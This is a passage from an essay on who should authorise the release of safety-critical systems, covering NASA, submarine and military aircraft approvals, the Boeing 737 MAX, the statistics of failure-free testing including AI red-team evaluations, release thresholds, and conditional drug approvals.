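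But a technical authority who thinks a project decision unwise cannot stop it if no agency standard is at stake. The engineer can file a formal dissent, which is recorded and goes up both chains of command, but the manager may proceed in the meantime after informing the level above. The technical authority's power is narrower than Geveden's signature and depends heavily on the standards, because an engineer with Boisjoly's worry and no written temperature limit to cite would have to rely on a formal dissent. In a management directive in effect until December 2025, NASA called the separation of project and institutional authorities the cornerstone of its governance (NASA, 2024).

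### Submarines and military aircraft

The Columbia investigators took much of their model from the US Navy. In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people on board, and two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a program to keep water out of its submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes how SUBSAFE divides the work. The technical authority determines which designs are acceptable. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, can choose only among those designs. A third organisation checks that the builders followed the requirements. It requires "objective quality evidence", the Navy's term for records of measurements or tests that someone else can verify, so a weld with no record doesn't count as sound even if the welder was skilled.

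The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that program managers also cannot adjust a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from both the technical authority and the organisation that verifies compliance. The Naval Sea Systems Command then certifies the submarine for unrestricted operation. When the program began, submarines without the new certification had to stay within limits on depth and manoeuvres, so the Navy could keep using them while the missing work was done.

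The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, whereas it lost 16 submarines outside combat in the half-century before the program. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not completed certification. The separation of roles can't explain the whole difference, because submarine design and training improved over the same period. SUBSAFE also covers a narrow set of hazards that engineers understand well, and it has been relatively free of budget pressure. An organisation whose main hazards are still unknown could copy the structure without getting the same results.

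Britain's armed forces separated the roles after a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006. It had just refuelled in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case that left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. A Ministry of Defence team accepted the safety case, and its leader was responsible for cost and delivery as well as airworthiness. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010.

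Several parties now share responsibility for approving a military aircraft for flight. The company that designed the aircraft supplies evidence to a type airworthiness authority, usually an engineer in the ministry's equipment organisation, who vouches for the design and recommends limits on its use. The regulator certifies the design. A separate release to service authority, in the headquarters of the service that will fly the aircraft, then issues a document setting out the permitted configurations and limits. Finally, a duty holder, a named commander with personal responsibility for risk to life, decides whether to operate the aircraft within those limits, and may decline even when the release is valid.

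| System | Who recommends | Who can block | Who authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA since 2006 | The project manager | The technical authority, by refusing to waive an agency standard | A senior mission official or the Administrator |
| US Navy SUBSAFE | The program manager, from designs already judged acceptable | The technical authority and the compliance verifiers | The Naval Sea Systems Command |
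| UK military aircraft | The type airworthiness authority | The regulator, the release to service authority and the duty holder | The release to service authority, then the duty holder for actual flying |

The British chain assigns responsibility after release most clearly, because the duty holder stays responsible for as long as the aircraft flies. Its weakness is that the releasing authority belongs to the service that wants the aircraft, a problem the RAF had already met with its Chinook helicopters in the 1990s. The regulator is meant to compensate for this.

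### Separation on paper: the Boeing 737 MAX

In American civil aviation, engineering judgement and the power to release are less separate than they appear. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, but the FAA has never had enough specialists to examine every part of a new aircraft, and the law lets it appoint company employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. Boeing, the applicant, paid these employees' salaries while they made findings for the regulator.

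The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change, although some of the agency's flight test staff did.

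The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee found several occasions when the company's authorised representatives failed to give the regulator important safety information, including some when a representative had raised a concern inside Boeing but did not take it to the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

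A survey of perceptions doesn't show that pressure changed any particular finding, but other inquiries raised similar concerns. An international panel of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure in 2019 and attributed them partly to conflicting priorities. In 2021 the inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough.

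Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new representative at the makers of large airliners and assign them advisers from its own staff. Supervisors who interfere with a representative's work face civil penalties, and companies may not stop representatives from talking to the FAA directly. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can control the aircraft without direct pilot input.

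These provisions address the MCAS failure quite precisely, but they leave the representatives on the company's payroll. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible through pay and through the ranking that determines who is furloughed first.

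### Formal authority and real authority

The FAA signed the certificate, but Boeing largely decided what the FAA was approving on MCAS. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides useful terms for this situation. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision and tends to belong to whoever has the information.

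Their model has a superior with formal authority and a subordinate who proposes projects. Each can put effort into finding out which project is best. The superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior chooses her own favourite. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, she does best to approve his proposal, because their interests overlap at least partly. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither is informed, they do nothing, since an unknown project might be disastrous.

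For example, suppose a release authority learns enough to judge for herself in 10% of cases, and her engineers learn enough in 90%. She makes the decision herself 10% of the time, and the engineers effectively make it 81% of the time. In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough and the system is not released. All the approvals carry her signature, so an outsider reading the file could not tell whether she or the engineers had made the decision.

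The model also explains why signers stop investigating. Suppose the superior gains *B* from her favourite project and *αB* from the subordinate's, where *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her marginal return on investigating is then (1 − *αe*)*B*, which shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher *e*) and more trustworthy (higher *α*). Investigating less is sensible if she has judged *α* correctly. A regulator who has worked with a manufacturer for decades may overestimate *α*, and will then check too little just when the company is under commercial pressure.

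The model needs care when applied to safety, because it leaves out bystanders who suffer from a bad choice and assumes the subordinate never presents weak evidence as strong. Even so, its rule for ignorance was not followed on the Challenger call, when the participants went ahead with the launch without knowing whether the joint would hold at 26°F.

People who summarise evidence also gain authority over a decision. During Columbia's flight, whoever chose the title of a slide about the foam damage had more influence over the decision than the manager who read it. Engineers had estimated the damage with a model based on 3-cubic-inch test pieces of foam, while the piece that hit the wing was estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. They put this difference on the slide's last line, under a title suggesting that the results were conservative. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation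 Board, a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

NASA faced a newer version of this problem when it began buying rides on privately owned spacecraft. *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight* (Kennedy, 2018) reported that the agency's engineers had to endorse the safety of a flight without a role in approving the design. In design reviews they could only submit comments for the company to consider. They had more influence in the hazard reviews, but these came late, when changes were hard to make. They also had not always witnessed the tests the company cited. NASA limited their endorsement to areas where they had seen data, which was honest but left the rest of the spacecraft without an independent engineering opinion.

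One of these spacecraft, Boeing's Starliner, carried its first crew in June 2024. Thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and its two astronauts returned in another company's capsule in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation that found hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing, leadership mistakes and a breakdown in culture. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) adds that hands-off oversight had left the agency without enough knowledge of the spacecraft's systems to certify them with confidence. Scientific American reported that NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, called decision-making and leadership the most troubling failure. NASA had kept its formal authority throughout, and its technical authorities were in place.

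### What separation costs

Critics of separation reasonably object that when several people must sign, each may assume that another has done the hard checking. BAE Systems could point to QinetiQ's endorsement of the Nimrod safety case, QinetiQ could say that the ministry would decide, and the ministry could say that two expert companies were satisfied. Something similar happened while Starliner was docked at the space station. NASA did not declare a mishap, and Charles Precourt of its safety advisory panel said it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could decide, according to the news report *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Roberto (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that leaders at NASA and Boeing had conveyed a willingness to accept risk that divided the joint team. Engineers in such a team can feel that the decision has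 already been made, even when they have the formal right to object.

The usual reply is to give each signer a different question, as Griffin did at NASA, and to make one person accountable for the whole, such as NASA's project manager or Britain's duty holder. This seems right to me only where the questions really differ, because three people who all sign "this is safe to fly" provide less protection than one person who signs it after reading the evidence.

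 A system with many signatures needs someone to ask each signer what they personally checked.

Separation can also give a veto to people who lose nothing when a release is delayed. In the spring of 2005 NASA had up to 28 shuttle flights to complete before the fleet's retirement in 2010, and Government Executive heard private complaints about how long the waiver reviews were taking. An assessor in this position can always ask for one more test. But the project manager already argues for speed, backed by a budget, a staff and a deadline. If the assessor also worried about the schedule, nobody would argue for caution. NASA's appeal process lets a more senior official weigh both arguments. It works best with a time limit, because otherwise either party can win by stalling.

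The hardest objection to answer is that the people who understand a system best are usually those who built it, so taking the decision away from them gives it to people who know less. NASA made this problem worse in 1996, when it handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and the agency came to depend on the contractor for technical support. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him also has less reason to investigate.

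Independent assessors can build their own knowledge, but doing so is expensive. In 2003 the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks rockets for the US Air Force, had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Its engineers followed each rocket from the design requirements to the post-flight review, and before launch they told the Air Force by letter whether the rocket was ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9% of launches under this system failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The two groups flew different rockets for different customers, so the independent checks probably explain only part of the gap.

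Few organisations can afford a second engineering department. A smaller organisation may do better to keep the judgement with an engineer who works on the system every day, have someone other than the project manager decide that engineer's pay and promotion, and guarantee the engineer direct access to the release authority. This engineer would know much more about the system than an outside signatory who sees only the project's slides, although the outsider would look more independent.

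## Deciding how much missing evidence is too much

A test report with no failures can mislead engineers and signatories, even when the engineers are free to object and the signatories are free to refuse. They have to decide whether the tests were enough. Part of that decision is arithmetic, and the rest depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and who would suffer from it.

### What clean tests prove

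Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and each use is independent. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the failure rate at which a run without failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this rate is close to 3/*n*. It is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above 3%.

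After 5,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, which is too high to support a target of at most 1 failure in 10,000 uses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 5,000 trials without a failure 60.7% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29,956 trials. Kaur studied tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers, and the largest of the eight test sets she examined had 2,100 prompts. A set of that size can provide good evidence about harms that occur once in 100 prompts, for which 299 clean trials are enough, but very little about rare ones.

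A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the same target would need about 47,000 trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again. This is a reason not to leave the failure out of the count, as engineers may want to do once they have fixed the fault.

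Testing alone cannot establish the highest levels of reliability. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To get even odds on a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need more than 11 years.

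A builder's track record helps less than one might hope. If the builder's last ten products all met such a target, the same reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, or an 8% chance of missing it. Mathematical proof can do more. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a one-in-a-billion failure rate by sampling takes about three billion runs without a failure. If engineers can prove the program correct for all but a thousandth of the inputs it will meet, they need only three million such runs on the remainder. If they can prove it for all but a millionth, they need only 3,000. But a proof covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, so it gives no protection if that description is wrong.

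Designers can also avoid depending on a number that nobody can verify. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British nuclear guidelines never allowed assessors to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so in practice plants needed separate backup protection. Certifiers of airliner software judged how the developers had worked and set no numerical limit on software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach gave far less assurance than such systems need.

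### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. AI testers often write many prompts from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard approximate correction. If prompts come in families of *m* and results within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* prompts count as about *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 5,000 prompts count as roughly 1,470 independent ones.

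She also compared two public test sets with 9,089 questions from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. Because those questions came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble a real attack. But a perfect record on one kind of input doesn't limit how often a system could fail on another, unless someone can argue that the two are alike.

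A very long run of tests without a failure can be a reason for suspicion. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) modelled assessors who need to show that a nuclear plant's protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, the target for a backup system at Sizewell B in England. The assessors allow a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, and always adopt the most pessimistic view consistent with their beliefs. As tests without failures accumulate, their confidence in the system rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. At some point it becomes easier to believe that the tests are too easy, or that the failure-detection equipment is broken, than that the system is so reliable. Assessors can address this by checking the tests themselves, for example by planting known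 faults to see whether the tests detect them.

Records can also leave out important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between these errors, and Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious attempts to allow for the missing detail can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

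The signatory also needs to know what counts as one use. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 uses means 100 failures a day for a service used a million times a day. This conversion is harder for AI agents, because an agent can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where the agent fails all ten trials of each step in testing. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts before this record no longer supports a limit of 1% on its chance of completing the task. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10.

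### A threshold for release

Even a perfectly representative test gives only a limit on the failure rate, and a signatory needs to know whether to release. Let *H* be the harm from releasing an unsafe system and *D* the cost of holding back a safe one, in the same units. If the system is unsafe with probability *q*, releasing it has an expected cost of *qH*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D*. Release is the better choice when *qH* is less than (1 − *q*)*D*, which rearranges to

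*q* < *D*/(*H* + *D*).

With *H* = 100 and *D* = 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so people can use the formula without putting a price on a life if they can say how many times worse one mistake is than the other.

To calculate *q* from test results, someone has to estimate how likely the system was to be unsafe before the tests, so *q* differs from the 95% limit given by the rule of three. Suppose engineers put this at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Assume an unsafe system fails once in 10,000 uses and a safe one never fails in this way. An unsafe system then has a 60.7% chance of passing 5,000 trials, so a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.607 and *q* falls to about 6.3%. This is still far above the 1% threshold, which would take about 24,000 clean trials to reach.

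*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that skipping this step and cautiously treating the 95% limit as the actual failure rate can backfire in later calculations. A decision needs the whole range of plausible failure rates and how likely each is. For example, suppose a hospital has used a new valve 300 times without a failure, and its old valve is known to fail 0.5% of the time. The limit for the new valve is 1%, so a cautious buyer who compares the two numbers keeps the old valve, even if the new one is probably better.

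The threshold changes dramatically if the signatory bears only part of the harm:

| Who signs | Harm borne if an unsafe system is released | Cost borne if a safe system is held back | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears both in full | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| A builder who bears 5% of *H* | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| A regulator who bears 5% of *D* | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05% |

In the example above, the builder would release the system without running any trials, because 10% is already below 17%. The regulator would still refuse it after 50,000 clean trials. Both may be honest and good at statistics, and they may agree completely about *q*. Many signatories care about harm to strangers, but an organisation shouldn't rely on this when it can choose who sets the threshold.

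The threshold should therefore come from someone who answers both to the people a release could hurt and to those who would suffer from delay. Engineers should estimate *q*, because that is a technical matter. The signatory can then compare it with the threshold, which somebody else fixed before the results came in. Alternatively, fines and liability can increase the builder's share of *H*. This works for moderate harms, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, so its share shrinks as the possible disaster grows.

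Medicine shows how much the right threshold can vary. American drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes. (This differs from *q*, the chance that the particular drug under review is a bad one.) Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of wrong approvals against the harm of wrong rejections for different diseases. The best error rate was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo noted that medicine took its customary figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences. The study's results depend on how it valued the harms, and other people could reasonably choose other values. A single limit for every disease also depends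 on such a valuation, but leaves it unstated.

Draft guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2026 would let trials that formally use substantial prior information replace the fixed limit on false approvals with criteria based on risk and benefit. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, welcome this but say it is crucial to agree the criteria in advance. They cite a survey of 912 applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning and that some approvals followed a new interpretation of old evidence. Whoever wants a release will try to change the threshold if it can still be changed after the results are known.

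### When another test is worth the wait

A signatory can also postpone the decision and ask for another test. Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) showed that a test is worth ordering only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, because outside that range the doctor would do the same thing whatever the result.

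In the release example, 5,000 clean trials left *q* at 6.3%, so the signatory should hold the system back, at an expected cost of 0.94. Suppose a team of skilled attackers offers to examine it. They would break 90% of unsafe systems, but would also raise a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. If the system survives, *q* drops to 0.7% and the signatory can release it. The expected cost with the examination is 0.73, of which 0.63 comes from unsafe systems the attackers miss and 0.09 from safe ones they wrongly reject (the figures are rounded). The examination saves 0.21, so it is worth having if its price plus the cost of the delay is less than about a fifth of *D*.

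Even if it were free, this examination would be useful only when *q* is between about 0.1% and 8%. Below that range, the signatory should release the system even after an alarm, because the alarm is probably false. Above it, surviving the examination is not reassuring enough to justify release.

A weaker test may not change the decision on its own. If it catches half of all unsafe systems and never fails a safe one, a pass reduces *q* from 6.3% to 3.3%, and the signatory still has to refuse. But passing three such tests would reduce *q* to 0.8% if they miss different things. Someone who judged each test separately would run none of them, so it is better to evaluate the whole program before starting. In drug trials, interim analyses let researchers plan in advance when to stop.

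A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can also save a great deal of time. Kaur calculates that one attack campaign with the 90% and 10% rates above provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, if the list provokes harm once in 1,000 prompts from an unsafe model and half as often from a safe one. These rates are illustrative. To measure the 90% rate, testers need a model they know is dangerous, and they rarely report having tried their methods on one.

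### What a second signature adds

Organisations often respond to doubt by asking someone else to sign as well. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one member can approve it.

Suppose each reviewer passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If two independent reviewers must both approve, about 90% of safe systems (0.95 × 0.95) and 4% of unsafe ones (0.2 × 0.2) pass. If one approval is enough, a system is rejected only when both reviewers reject it, so 99.75% of safe systems and 36% of unsafe ones pass. The last column of this table assumes that 10% of systems are unsafe before review.

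| Arrangement | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Chance that an approved system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Both must approve, independently | 90% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Both must approve, but the second copies the first half the time | 93% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Either may approve | 99.75% | 36% | 3.9% |

If the release threshold is a 1% chance that the system is unsafe, two approvals are enough only when the reviewers judge independently. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time, the chance that both approve an unsafe system triples from 4% to 12%, and their signatures no longer justify release. The file looks the same in both cases, so a simple precaution is to have the second reviewer record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

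Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in software, where engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping they will fail on different inputs. The versions fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all unsafe systems have an obvious fault that every reviewer catches, and the other half have a subtle one that each reviewer misses 40% of the time. Each reviewer passes 20% of unsafe systems, but two reviewers both pass 8%, twice the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent. A second reviewer with different training or different tests is therefore worth more than one with the same background as the first.

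Requiring more signatures eventually does more harm than good, because each added reviewer also blocks some safe systems. With *H* = 100, *D* = 1 and the error rates above, four independent reviewers give the lowest expected loss, even without counting their time. With a fifth, the loss from blocking more safe systems outweighs the extra protection. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz also count the cost of each evaluation, which lowers the best number of reviewers further.

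Letting either reviewer approve a release can be the right rule. In the 1984 working paper that preceded their article, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were the more plausible ones, but they had in mind economic projects, where missing a good one can cost as much as backing a bad one. The either-may-approve rule would also be the best of the four in the table if holding back a safe system were ten times as bad as releasing an unsafe one, as it might be for a drug against an otherwise untreatable fatal disease.

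### Two default rules

Many organisations never calculate a threshold and instead rely on a default rule, either "hold until shown safe" or "release unless shown dangerous". The two rules often give the same answer when the evidence is strong. But 5,000 trials without a failure, against a target of one failure in 10,000, show neither safety nor danger, so an organisation would hold the system under the first rule and release it under the second. This is why reversing the burden of proof mattered so much on the eve of the Challenger launch, and it matters again when AI developers say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability.

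The best argument for holding is that the builder controls most of the evidence. A builder that must show its system is safe has a reason to run the difficult tests, but if others must show that the system is dangerous, the builder does better by not running them. Medicine's history also supports holding. Kaur recalls that early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, until failures such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, led to the requirement for trials large enough to detect the effects being studied. An organisation can also reverse a hold next month, but it may be unable to reverse a release or an accident.

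The case for releasing is strongest when people are already dying. Imagine a medicine that would save 5,000 lives a year but has a 5% chance of a hidden side effect, which would kill 1,000 people before doctors noticed and withdrew the medicine. A further six-month trial would show whether the side effect exists, but there is a 95% chance that it doesn't, in which case 2,500 patients would die waiting for a safe medicine. On average, delaying release for the trial would lead to about 2,400 deaths and prevent 50. In the terms used above, *H* is 1,000 and *D* is 2,500, so the threshold is 71%, far above the 5% chance of danger.

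An imperfect new system may also be safer than the one it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Requiring the robot to be nearly perfect would then leave patients with the surgeons' higher error rate.

Holding a release by default suits systems that could do far more harm than a delay would, especially if they endanger bystanders and cannot be recalled. Releasing by default suits treatments for people who have few alternatives, understand the uncertainty and can stop if something goes wrong. I would also hold most other safety-critical systems by default, mainly because a hold makes the builder look for problems. But whoever imposes the hold should name the test result that would end it, set a date for the next decision, and record who is likely to suffer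 in the meantime.

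## Releasing under conditions, and withdrawing a release

A release authority that can justify neither a full release nor a refusal can grant a conditional release, which is limited in scope, users or time. The builder must still supply the missing evidence. Careful limits can keep people away from an untested hazard while the tests continue. But withdrawing a system that customers depend on is much harder than not releasing it in the first place, so the authority needs to plan how the release will end before allowing it to begin.

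### Flying on partial evidence

Britain's armed forces have two special clearances for flying an aircraft in ways that its normal safety evidence doesn't support. The rules were in *Regulatory Article (RA) 1330* (2014) until the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) withdrew it and merged it into its main regulation on release to service. The MAA's 2025 consultation draft, *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System*, sets out both clearances. Most of the changes it proposed were to terminology. The final text, Issue 9 of *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014), followed on 28 November 2025.

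A clearance with limited evidence applies when engineers lack a fully substantiated safety assessment but judge from the available evidence that the aircraft still meets its design safety target. An operational emergency clearance applies to flights that are likely to put more lives at risk than that target allows. Crews may use it only during enemy action or another life-threatening emergency, in training for one, or in trials for contingency plans. A commander can therefore tell from the type of clearance whether the engineers are unsure about a danger or expect it.

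Canada's nearest equivalent is the provisional airworthiness clearance, for an aircraft that doesn't yet meet every requirement for full clearance. The rules are in the Department of National Defence's *DAOD 2015-3, Aircraft Release to Service* (2020), last modified in August 2025.

| Clearance | Who grants it | What they need to see | Limits | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, limited evidence | The release to service authority; the defence secretary if it covers a whole aircraft | On balance, the risk is within the design safety target | Stated aircraft, units or operations | Up to 5 years, with a review at least every 12 months |
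| UK, operational emergency | The release to service authority; the operating duty holder then enables its use | An operational need and a safety analysis of the extra risk | A given activity | A defined period, with a review at least every 12 months |
| Canada, provisional | The Chief of the Air Force Staff, advised by the technical, operational and investigative authorities | Measures that ensure an acceptable level of safety | Any conditions set at release | No limit in the directive |

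The British draft requires a register of every special clearance, with its review date and the arrangements for ending it. The engineer responsible for the design recommends the clearance, but the duty holders who command the flying own the remaining risk. An MAA amendment of 2015 introduced the five-year limit, but a team that still lacks the evidence after five years can apply to the regulator to continue.

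The draft also allows clearances short of full use. Under an "installation only" clearance, a new radar may be fitted but not operated in flight. Under "switch-on only", the crew may operate it but must not rely on it. Aircrew should be able to observe any limits set for them on their displays or keep to them by following a procedure. The release to service authority may prohibit a use solely because nobody knows enough to say how likely a severe hazard is.

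The Canadian clearance depends more on one person. The Chief of the Air Force Staff, who accepts the gaps in the evidence, also commands the air force. As commander, the same officer approves the release and needs the aircraft. An earlier text of the directive, the Department of National Defence's *DAOD 2015-3, Release to Service* (2020), required a detailed written review and a timeline for full clearance. The current text drops both requirements and leaves the details to a separate airworthiness manual.

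### Medicines approved ahead of the proof

American regulators have used conditional release on a much larger scale. They introduced accelerated approval during the HIV/AIDS crisis because patients were dying while they waited for long trials. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA may approve a drug because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure, such as tumour growth, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Scans can show within months whether tumours have stopped growing, but it may take years to learn whether patients live longer. The company usually has to find out whether they do in a confirmatory trial after approval.

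Patients can gain a lot from accelerated approval. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), Merck credits the pathway with making its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. The paper also cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022.

A surrogate endpoint, such as slower tumour growth, is used to predict a drug's benefit and gives little information about its harms. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it appeared to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and patients who took it did not live longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment.

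Federal inspectors found that by 2022 companies had missed the original completion dates for 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials. The FDA had also given conditional approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021, after its advisers voted against ordinary approval. Critics asked how the FDA could justify this when it already had evidence about the drug's clinical benefit and had found it inadequate.

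In late 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it approves a drug. Fewer patients join a trial once their doctors can prescribe the drug, so releasing it can prevent the company from collecting the evidence it owes. Companies must also report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

The same law created a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval. The FDA can use it if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, if the trial fails to confirm the benefit, if other evidence counts against the drug, or if the company advertises the drug misleadingly. The company still gets notice, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. Companies have contested only three withdrawals. Withdrawing Avastin took 11 months, and withdrawing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, took 30. Withdrawing Pepaxto, a blood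 cancer drug, took seven months. It was the first case under the new procedure, according to the law firm Troutman (2024).

In *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, Ronnebaum reviewed approvals from 1992 to 2025, leaving out some products such as vaccines and gene therapies. Companies had verified the benefit in 60% of cases, 26% were still in trials, and 14% had ended in withdrawal. Of the cases with an outcome, about one in five ended in withdrawal. That rate is acceptable for a system that deliberately approves drugs early, provided the failed drugs come off the market quickly. For cancer drugs, Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. They also caution that a verified benefit can be modest. Of the cancer drugs that received accelerated approval based on tumour progression between 2013 and 2017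 and later gained full approval, a third had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life.

Late trials are still a problem, though a smaller one. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late and one was almost five years late. New approvals keep adding to the work, and the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* lists 14 by early December 2025.

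The 2022 law did not make these approvals expire. If a company misses its deadline, the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts or the company withdraws it. Sarepta, for example, missed the deadline for confirmatory data on Exondys 51, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, and still sells the drug. The FDA approved it in 2016, when patients in trials had less than 1% of the normal level of a muscle protein. Key FDA staff had thought that at least 10% would be needed to predict a benefit.

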